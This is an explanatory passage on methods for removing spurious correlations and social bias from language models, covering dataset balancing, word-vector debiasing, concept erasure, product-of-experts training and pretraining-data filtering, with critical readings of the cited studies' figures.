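A developer with a list of suspect words can balance the training examples so that no listed word is correlated with a label, or edit the vectors that represent those words. Both methods can largely remove the correlation they target, but a network can often reach the same prediction through a combination of features that nobody adjusted.

### Four balanced reviews

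Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate the problem with four very short reviews.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no word on its own carries any information about the label. A predictor that scores each word and adds the scores minimises its loss by assigning every review a probability of 0.5. The two words together, however, determine the label. If "very" and "good" count as 1 and "not" and "bad" as −1, the label is positive exactly when the product is 1. Any network that can learn combinations of words can classify all four reviews correctly.

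A network can do so by learning what "not" does or by memorising the four pairs, and both fit the data. The difference appears with "not very good", which a model that memorised the pairs will classify as positive because it contains "very good".

Weighting reviews to balance the labels for each word leaves such pairs predictive of the label. Suppose a collection has 90 copies each of "very good" and "very bad" but only 10 each of "not good" and "not bad", so that 90% of the reviews with "good" are positive. Counting every "not" review nine times makes each of the four words equally common in positive and negative reviews. However, "very good" is still always positive, and a model that learned the pairs will again label 90% of the reviews with "good" as positive when it sees new reviews with the original mix. Those predictions are correct here, but the model would recover a bias in the same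 way if the pairs were artefacts.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

Serrano and colleagues tried balancing real datasets. To detect bias, they used the permutation test described earlier, which compares a model's errors on examples with usual and unusual labels. For example, if a model makes four errors across 20 examples, ten with usual labels and ten with unusual ones, the probability that all four fall on unusual examples by chance is 210/4,845, or about 4%.

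They then reweighted the training examples with the aim that, for every word j and label y,

[total weight of examples with word j and label y] / [total weight of examples with word j] = 1 / [number of labels].

A program set the weights to minimise the sum of the squared errors in these equations. During training, each example's loss was multiplied by a number proportional to the example's weight. The table shows how many percentage points the labels were from balance on average, for all words that occurred at least 100 times and for 200 random pairs of adjacent words. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions are duplicates.

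| Dataset | Words | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

The weights reduced the single-word correlations but increased the two-word ones, which doubled in SNLI. On MultiNLI, which already had little single-word bias, the method increased even that bias (from 2.2 to 8.4 points), so the researchers left it out of the later experiments.

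Balancing individual words can unbalance pairs of words. Suppose a word occurs in 90 contradictions and 10 entailments, and a pair containing it occurs in five of each. To balance the word, each entailment containing it must count nine times. The pair, which previously didn't predict either label, then has a weight of 45 for entailment and 5 for contradiction, so it now predicts entailment 90% of the time.

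### The bias that remained

Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each weighted dataset. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, from scratch so that no pretraining text could affect the results. The table shows the permutation test's p-values. Smaller values are stronger evidence of bias.

| Model | Dataset | Original weights | Balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
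| RoBERTa | SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa | QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM | SNLI | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM | QNLI | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM | QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

Balancing weakened the evidence of bias in most cases, but only the RoBERTa models trained on QNLI showed no significant evidence of it afterwards. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary validation data changed by only about one percentage point. Because the LSTMs had no pretraining, their bias must have come from the labelled data.

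Serrano and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that weighting makes existing examples count more but adds no new ones. If a word has 13 examples with unusual labels, the model still sees only those 13, and some may be poor examples. In SNLI, "favourite" usually goes with "neutral", since a photograph rarely shows what someone likes best, and the few examples with other labels may be mistakes or oddities. The second explanation is that two-word correlations rise, and a model could use them to relearn the single-word bias.

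The experiment does not separate these explanations, and its p-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. The SNLI weights removed only about 30% of the single-word imbalance, so some bias should have remained regardless. The failure on QQP is more informative, because the weights removed about 70% of the imbalance there and the evidence of bias stayed strong.

### How far should balancing go?

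The case for balancing every word comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" usually marks a favourable film review, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a competent reader takes the context into account. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write, which Gardner and colleagues do not count as understanding.

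They also show why collecting more data does not help. Suppose a writer thinks of examples in which "amazing" is equally often positive and negative, but discards each negative one with probability r and thinks of another. The share of positive examples among those with "amazing" becomes 1/(2 − r), or 52.6% when r is 0.1. That share stays the same however large the dataset grows, while the evidence for it increases. The usual test statistic is

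z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the balanced one and n the number of occurrences. For 52.6% against 50%, z is about 0.5 with 100 occurrences and 5.3 with 10,000.

On SNLI, this test flagged many more words than PMI had, including common ones such as "for", "to" and "near". Even these slight correlations seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI single words as its entire input. The average probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly correlated with that label than for the 50 least correlated. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural.

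Another way to balance a dataset is to have people make small edits to existing examples and label the results. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that the edited examples are free of single-word bias if edits change the label half the time. If every edit changes the label, a word associated with positive labels in the originals will be associated with negative labels in the edited versions. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for a typical word, and most of the correlations between words and labels disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many of these correlations as the originals.

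Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that the argument about "amazing" applies equally to pairs of words, since "very good" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so developers would have to balance pairs, then triples, and so on. Balancing the pairs in the four reviews would mean adding examples such as a negative "very good" and a positive "very bad" until the labels were random. If every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model has nothing left to learn. This proves only that balancing every combination is useless, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level would remove the spurious patterns and keep the useful ones.

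Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that developers should look for it, because understanding language depends on default assumptions. People are usually pleased to receive a gift, and readers assume this unless the text suggests otherwise. In a fully balanced dataset, gifts would disappoint as often as they pleased. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which are defaults that developers want to avoid, but expect balancing to be of limited use there too.

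They would rather add training text with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models decline to answer. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence does not say whether the surprise was pleasant. They also suggest replacing large fine-tuning datasets with a few examples. That may not be enough, since GPT-3 relied less on the premise in Elazar and colleagues' test when its prompt contained a few examples.

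In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) questions Gardner and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation, which underlies the dispute. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so the word "pizza" goes with positive reviews, as "amazing" does. Replacing "pizza" with "film" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The definition treats the two correlations alike, but only the one with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense.

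Eisenstein also shows that correlations between words and labels arise without any bias in the writers. Suppose one sentence in ten is negated, whatever its sentiment. If positive reviews read either "it was delicious" or "it wasn't disappointing", and negative reviews read either "it was disappointing" or "it wasn't delicious", then "delicious" appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. The word predicts the label only because negation is rare. To remove that correlation while keeping "not" uninformative, half of all sentences would have to be negated. Even then, adding "not" to a sentence would reverse its sentiment, although the word would not predict the label on its own.

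Counts alone therefore cannot identify a spurious correlation. Someone has to know, for instance, that the actors' names should not affect the sentiment of a film review. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that most correlated features in language tasks do affect the label, as "amazing" does and "pizza" does not. For those features, the aim should be to make the model use the word together with its context rather than ignore it.

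### Removing the gender direction from word vectors

Stereotypes in word vectors are a natural case for direct editing. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction g from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", and removed it from every word that is not gendered by definition:

w′ = w − (w · g) g,

where g has length one. Afterwards, "nurse" is exactly as close to "he" as to "she". Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors, called GN-GloVe, in a way that pushed gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then delete.

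*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) points out that such edits hardly change the similarities between the remaining words. Suppose each word vector has three numbers, the first of which is the gender direction, and "nurse" is (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), "caregiver" (0.4, 0.9, 0.1) and "welder" (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8). After the first number is set to zero, the cosine between "nurse" and "caregiver" is still almost 1, while that between "nurse" and "welder" is only 0.25. A program that learns something about nurses will still extend it to caregivers far more than to welders.

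To measure how much gender bias survived the editing, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother". They then used a program to sort the edited vectors for these words into two clusters without any labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table shows how often each method matched the words' original gender association, with chance at 50%. The last row gives the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of male-associated words among its nearest neighbours.

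| Test | Bolukbasi, before | Bolukbasi, after | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Women's names also remained significantly closer to family words, and men's names to career words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure the bias but does not determine it.

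The clustering figures probably overstate the problem for typical words, because the test used the most extreme ones. The female list included "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the male list "teammates" and "training camp", so the clusters may partly reflect topics that any useful set of vectors should keep apart. Still, if past hiring favoured men, a program trained on those decisions could learn to favour words that cluster with male ones, even if none of them is close to "he".

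Adversarial debiasing, another editing method, did better in a small test. It trains a second network to predict each word's gender association from its vector, and changes the vectors to make that network fail. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, found that this reduced clustering accuracy from 99% to 66%, while Bolukbasi and colleagues' method reduced it only to 89%. But the vectors came from one short book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with 1,312 distinct words, and Kenna did not test whether the edited vectors were still useful for other tasks.

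### What concept erasure can guarantee

Later methods, known as concept erasure, come with proofs. *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear classifier can predict a group from a set of vectors better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every group. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so equal average vectors give equal average scores, and with the usual loss functions, varying the score around that average cannot help. The method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

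r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Numbered as above, the four reviews are the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two positive reviews average (0, 0) and so do the two negative ones, so the data already meet LEACE's condition. A non-linear classifier can still recover every label by multiplying the two numbers. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can protect against every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated them is known in detail.

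*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, vectors can be edited so that no classifier can recover the group from them. These assumptions include that there are finitely many possible vectors and that different groups never share one. The edited vectors can then keep at most the information in the originals that isn't about the group. If there are 1,024 equally likely vectors (10 bits) and two equally common groups (1 bit), at most 9 bits can survive. In practice, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that its method made the group steadily harder to recover as it kept fewer dimensions.

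*LEACE* tested its method on short biographies that BERT had turned into vectors, with a linear classifier predicting each person's profession. It measured bias as the root mean square, across professions, of the gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

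A theorem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the reverse is true of the men. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it can help predict gender. The overall averages for women and men can be equal only if the score stops separating the professions or if its average differs between women and men in the same profession. LEACE equalises the overall averages but allows differences within a profession, which the gap measures.

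In tests on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, he and colleagues confirmed that such differences survive LEACE. They propose a variant that instead equalises the averages within each task label, but this leaves whatever the label reveals about the group. They did not test the variant on text. Both guarantees hold exactly only for the data used to fit the edit and may not hold for new data.

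### Does the bias return after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes far more parameters than training a linear classifier on fixed vectors does, so there are more ways it could restore a bias. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studied this with RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting occupations from biographies with the pronouns removed and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia.

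Before fine-tuning, researchers reduced the model's gender associations with a method that subtracts a bias direction from its word vectors. After fine-tuning on the biographies, the bias was nearly the same however strongly they applied the method. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Adding random noise to the vectors, or skipping pretraining, also left roughly the same pattern across occupations.

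The fine-tuning data explained most of the bias. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's. A change in the pretrained model's associations as large as the method had produced for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Balancing the fine-tuning data so that each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies hardly changed the fine-tuned model's bias. For the comments, the researchers deleted every training example that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay". The pretrained model kept much the same pattern of false positives across the terms (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), and it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. A model without pretraining lost the pattern after the same deletion (a correlation of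 0.09), but the pattern returned when a few mentions were left in the data.

Bias can enter through either stage of training, and removing it from one does not remove it from the other. In the deletion result, too, the model still predicts a pattern that was removed from the labelled data, but the evidence for it comes from pretraining rather than from the remaining labelled examples. The comparison is imperfect because the toxicity model without pretraining was much less accurate (67%, compared with 94%), and a weaker classifier may show less of any pattern. Steed and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model, in English, on two classification tasks.

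### Training against a biased partner

Product-of-experts training leaves the data and the vectors alone and changes the objective. A developer first trains a deliberately limited model, for example one that sees only the hypothesis, and then freezes it. The main model trains alongside it, and the loss applies to their combined prediction. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) gives the formula

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

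where p and b are the probabilities from the main model and the biased one. This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to one. After training, the developer discards the biased model and uses the main one alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction is the same as the biased model's. When the correct label is "contradiction", the error used to update the main model is 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, so the main model learns little from an example whose label the shortcut already predicts. When the correct label is "entailment", the error is 0.95, so the main model learns more than it would in ordinary training.

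The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the biased features and the rest of the example are independent given the label, and if all labels are equally common. Independence is a strong assumption for language, where one word affects the choice of the next. The method also depends on a biased model that captures the right shortcuts. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids having to name these shortcuts by letting a weak model find them during ordinary training, but such a model may also pick up legitimate cues.

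*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports results on SNLI for ELECTRA, a small model with 14 million parameters.

| | Ordinary training | Debiased training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.30% | 89.10% |
| Agreement with the hypothesis-only model | 49.85% | 45.00% |

The accuracy difference amounts to about 20 of 9,824 test examples, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell by more, 4.85 percentage points, but some agreement is expected because that model is often right. Mathew gives its accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results. The higher figure cannot apply to this comparison, because a model with that accuracy would have to agree with the debiased model on at least 46.8% of examples, which is more than the reported agreement. If the accuracy was 45.8%, the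 debiased model agreed with the hypothesis-only model no more often than a perfect model would. But other hypothesis-only classifiers have scored around 70% on SNLI, so this one probably missed many of the artefacts.

Despite the title, Mathew's formula is not a product of experts. It weights each training example by

1 / (cᵏ + ε),

where c is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, k is 1.5 and ε is a small constant. The weight ignores whether that model is right. A "nobody" sentence labelled "entailment" therefore counts for less, although it is the kind of example that could teach the model to distrust the word, and a true product of experts would emphasise it. The study's comparison of different values of k is a simulation, so it provides no evidence that 1.5 is the best choice.

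On 150 test examples with both a negation and heavy word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. A larger test set in which the shortcuts give the wrong answer, like HANS, would be more informative than agreement with a weak partner model. According to Mathew, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* reported substantial gains on such test sets.

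## Filtering the text used for pretraining

A model can carry a bias from pretraining into later tasks, even when its fine-tuning data are balanced. Developers can try to prevent this by filtering the pretraining text. Experiments show that filtering can keep a model from learning a specialised subject, but there is much less evidence that it can remove a stereotype.

### Word lists, classifiers and quality scores

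The simplest filter deletes every document that contains a word on a list. It is fast, and anyone can inspect the list, but it treats "virus" the same way whether the word refers to a disease or a computer program. It also misses text that expresses the same idea in other words.

A classifier estimates the probability that a document contains unwanted material, and the developer deletes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose 1% of a million documents are unwanted, and the classifier flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The developer would then delete 9,500 unwanted documents and 49,500 harmless ones, and miss 500 unwanted ones. Lowering the threshold would remove some of those 500 but also more harmless text.

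Classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they can also learn artefacts of those examples. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tested a stereotype detector whose training data included StereoSet, a collection of sentences written to test for stereotypes. It correctly classified 93% of simple StereoSet sentences but only 58% of sentences from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. The second set was probably harder in any case, because the researchers chose sentences on which existing detectors agreed to varying degrees.

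Developers can combine the two methods. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) first used a word list to pick out documents with at least two suspect terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two, so a slower classifier needed to check only the rest.

A quality filter uses a classifier to score how good each document is as training text, and the developer keeps, for example, the top 10%. A well-written obituary or novel may contain many stereotypes, so any effect of the filter on bias is incidental.

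### How early stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues studied when models acquire stereotypes, using more than 780 checkpoints from several families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They relied mainly on two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences on subjects such as race, age and religion. One pair is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 items about race, profession, gender and religion. One item offers "Asian", "Hispanic" and "fox" as endings for "The chess player was". The nonsensical option, "fox", tests whether the model understands the sentence at all.

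On both benchmarks, the bias score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% is meant to indicate no overall preference.

The scores rose most steeply near the start of training. For the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, this was within the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores from a separate run with more detailed records of the early steps.

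| Training step | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion | Social class and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 57% | 53% | 21% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 62% | 54% | 41% | 65% |
| 20,000 | 58% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 71% |

The first row shows a weakness of the benchmark. At step 0, the network is untrained and cannot have learned any stereotypes, yet it scores 57% on gender and 21% on religion. These scores probably come from accidental differences between the sentences, such as word length. The trained model's score of 41% on religion therefore does not show that it is biased against religious stereotypes, since the score nearly doubled during training.

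The bias scores rose with the models' general language ability. Across checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the CrowS-Pairs score and a test of predicting the last word of a passage was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on which checkpoints the researchers included. Many things a model learns early and retains would correlate with language ability in this way, so the correlation is weak evidence that learning language requires learning stereotypes.

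The correlation between PMI and the models' preferences is more informative because it comes from comparing sentence pairs within one model. It held for most kinds of bias in both models the researchers checked. They counted two words as occurring together if they appeared within 40 words of each other.

Even this correlation does not show which sentences the model learned the preference from. The model could have learned it mainly from sentences about related words. PMI could still predict the preference in that case, but deleting the sentences that contain the pair might hardly change it.

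### Twenty-five recipes for training text

Changing the training text is a better test of what causes the preference. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with 1 billion parameters, trained on different text with the other settings kept fixed. For some models, the developers had left out a source such as Reddit. For others, they had mixed two corpora in different proportions or applied quality filters.

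The models had broadly similar bias profiles. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Varying the proportions of two corpora also gave no clear trend. The StereoSet score was 61.0% when none of the text came from a corpus called DCLM-Baseline, 63.5% when three quarters of it did, and 61.9% when all of it did.

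Yahia and colleagues also tested one quality filter, which kept the top 10% of documents, on two corpora, Falcon+CC and DCLM-Baseline. On CrowS-Pairs, the filter raised the bias score by 3.70 points for Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. On StereoSet, it raised the scores by 2.00 and 1.00 points, respectively. They conclude that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus and the kind of bias.

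Chance could account for much of this difference. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights. Their CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two training runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2). The fall of 1.85 points would then be about one standard deviation, which is a typical size for a change due to chance alone, and the rise of 3.70 points would be about two.

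Scores for single kinds of bias are even less reliable. Across the ten seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. Only 72 pairs are about appearance, so that range is a difference of 14 pairs.

The results show that ordinary choices about sources and quality do not reliably reduce these scores. A filter aimed at stereotypes might do better, but none of the 25 recipes was designed to remove them.

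### The small effect of later training

Filtering the pretraining text matters more if later training leaves stereotypes in place. Yahia and colleagues found that overall scores stayed fairly stable through the later stages, including training on instructions and on human preferences. In three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they also measured the average difference in log-probability between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. For professions, later training increased this difference by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and reduced it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, the difference fell slightly in all three.

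The models also seemed to represent the stereotypes the same way after later training as before it. The researchers disrupted a model's preference by adding random noise to the vector of the word naming the group, then replaced some of the disrupted internal vectors with undisrupted ones. In the model after later training, vectors from before that training restored the preference about as well as the model's own vectors did, and vice versa.

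These tests measure the probabilities of whole sentences, and a chatbot may avoid stereotypes in its answers while still giving the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The dialect study found a similar gap between overt and covert stereotypes in GPT-3.5. Yahia and colleagues reasonably argue that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining, but their results do not show that filtering would do this.

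### Finding the documents behind an association

Deleting a small number of carefully chosen documents can remove an association from word vectors. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* finds these documents with an influence function, as in the grammar experiments, which estimates how much the effect size on the word association test would change without each document. GloVe learns from a table that counts how often words occur near each other, and this table is the sum of the tables for each document. The researchers could therefore subtract one document's counts and estimate how the test words' vectors would change, while holding the rest of the model fixed.

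They applied this to 20 years of *New York Times* articles. In word vectors trained on these articles, science words were closer to male words and arts words to female ones (an effect size of 1.14). Most articles had almost no influence on this result. To check their estimates, the researchers removed sets of articles and trained new vectors. The estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes.

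Removing the 1,000 articles (0.07% of the corpus) that contributed most to the association reversed it. The researchers also removed the top 10,000 articles (less than 1% of the corpus) and trained vectors with word2vec, a different method from the one they had used to choose the articles. The effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, and the vectors did as well as before on a test of analogies. Removing random sets of articles rarely made a significant difference.

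Many of the most influential articles were predictable, such as obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, almost all men. However, some contained only synonyms of the science and arts words in the test, so a filter that looked for the test words near male or female words would have missed them. On a smaller corpus from Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles chosen by the influence method reduced the effect size by 40%, compared with 4% for ten articles chosen using word counts.

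The results probably overstate how much of the stereotype was removed. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way, and each word counts equally in the test. Removing these articles can therefore bring the score close to zero while leaving other science words near male words. The researchers also measured the result with a second method, but used the same words.

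### Removing specialised knowledge

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from attempts to keep models from learning a whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents about specialised biology that someone could misuse. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage.

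The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions, but many contained artefacts that hinted at the answer. The longest of the four options was correct 46% of the time, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. When the researchers instead compared the probability of each answer, measured without the other options in the prompt, the filtered models scored at about chance.

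Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Models trained on the filtered text also resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. However, they could still use information about the subject when it appeared in the prompt.

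*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) made filtering more precise by targeting single tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can act on just the medical words. Rathi and Radford tested two versions, one that left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them, and one that replaced them with a placeholder.

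The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the filtering was meant to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest model trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to roughly chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

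Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, even though a larger model could learn more from the few medical passages that the filter missed. Filtered models got better at predicting medical text as size increased, but by less than unfiltered models did, so the gap widened. The largest model was small by current standards, and the trend may not continue.

### Why some patterns are easier to remove

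O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small part of the training text. They contrast this with tendencies that need no precise knowledge, such as writing toxic text. Earlier studies had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies after safety training.

Even a good filter misses many documents when the content it targets is common. If a technical result appears in 100 documents and the filter catches 99% of them, one document remains. If a stereotype appears in 10 million documents, the same filter leaves 100,000.

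The text left after filtering also contains more indirect evidence for a stereotype than for an arbitrary fact. A person who has never read a compound's boiling point can estimate it from similar compounds, but can't work out the exact figure. But a model can pick up a stereotype about nurses from sentences about similar jobs, and a rough version of the stereotype is enough to produce the bias.

Widely known facts can survive deletion for the same reason, as many did in the earlier experiment on facts from Wikipedia. Whether a pattern survives depends on how much of the remaining text supports it, and that text may contain as much evidence about a famous capital city as it does for a stereotype.

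Rathi and Radford also note that a model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar, and they could train such a model to refuse these questions. The words in a toxic sentence, however, also occur in harmless ones. The same is true of stereotypes. No single token in "The nurse said that she was late" is objectionable, so a token filter would have no obvious token to hide.

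This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. They compare different subjects, filters and measures, and none trained a language model on a large pretraining corpus with the stereotypes deleted.

### What filters do to text about minorities

Filters can also remove harmless text about the people they are meant to protect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, cite two studies from 2021. Dodge and colleagues found that filtering with word lists removed non-pornographic text by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. Xu and colleagues found that filtering out words that mark a person's identity can make a model work less well for people with that identity.

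A filter that treats a minority group's name as a warning sign can strengthen the association between the group and hostile text that it was meant to weaken. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention the group, and 100 of them are hostile. The filter deletes 60% of the harmless sentences but only half of the hostile ones, because many hostile sentences contain none of the insults on the filter's list. That leaves 360 harmless sentences and 50 hostile ones, so the hostile share rises from 10% to about 12%. The share rises whenever the filter deletes harmless sentences at a higher rate than hostile ones.

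Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and two were classifiers for toxic or abusive text. All four missed an advertisement in which a young woman offers a man "a very exclusive service", while one classifier flagged a sentence about examining warts. Among the sentences that none of the filters flagged, a separate safety model labelled 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

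The list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The list of slurs, however, flagged a smaller share of sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned people who are not transgender (5.7%).

The researchers calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages are not the chances that a filter would delete an ordinary sentence about each group. A higher figure for one filter could mean that the other filters flagged fewer sentences about that group. The comparison shows that the filters treat groups differently, but not how much text about each group they would remove overall.

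Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This figure probably does not apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but since both usually kept sentences, they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

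Their reasons show why no filter can satisfy everyone. They wanted to remove some sentences about sex work because they treated women as commodities, but to keep others because deleting them would make sex workers invisible.

### Deleting examples or adding counterexamples

Developers can also leave the stereotyped text in place and add text that contradicts it. Suppose a pronoun follows "professor" in 100 training sentences, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". Suppose also that sentences about lecturers and scientists influence the model's prediction as much as 100 more sentences about professors with the same 80/20 split. The table shows what the model would predict if it pooled all this evidence.

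| Change to the "professor" sentences | "He" left | "She" left | Predicted share of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Delete all of them | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Delete 60 with "he" | 20 | 20 | 71% |
| Add 60 with "she" | 80 | 80 | 62% |

Deleting every sentence about professors changes nothing in this example, because the model then relies on the related words. Deleting some of the sentences or adding others would balance them, but adding leaves 160 sentences to outweigh the related words, while deleting leaves 40. Real networks do not combine evidence this neatly, but their shared weights create the same kind of competition between the sentences about professors and the related words.

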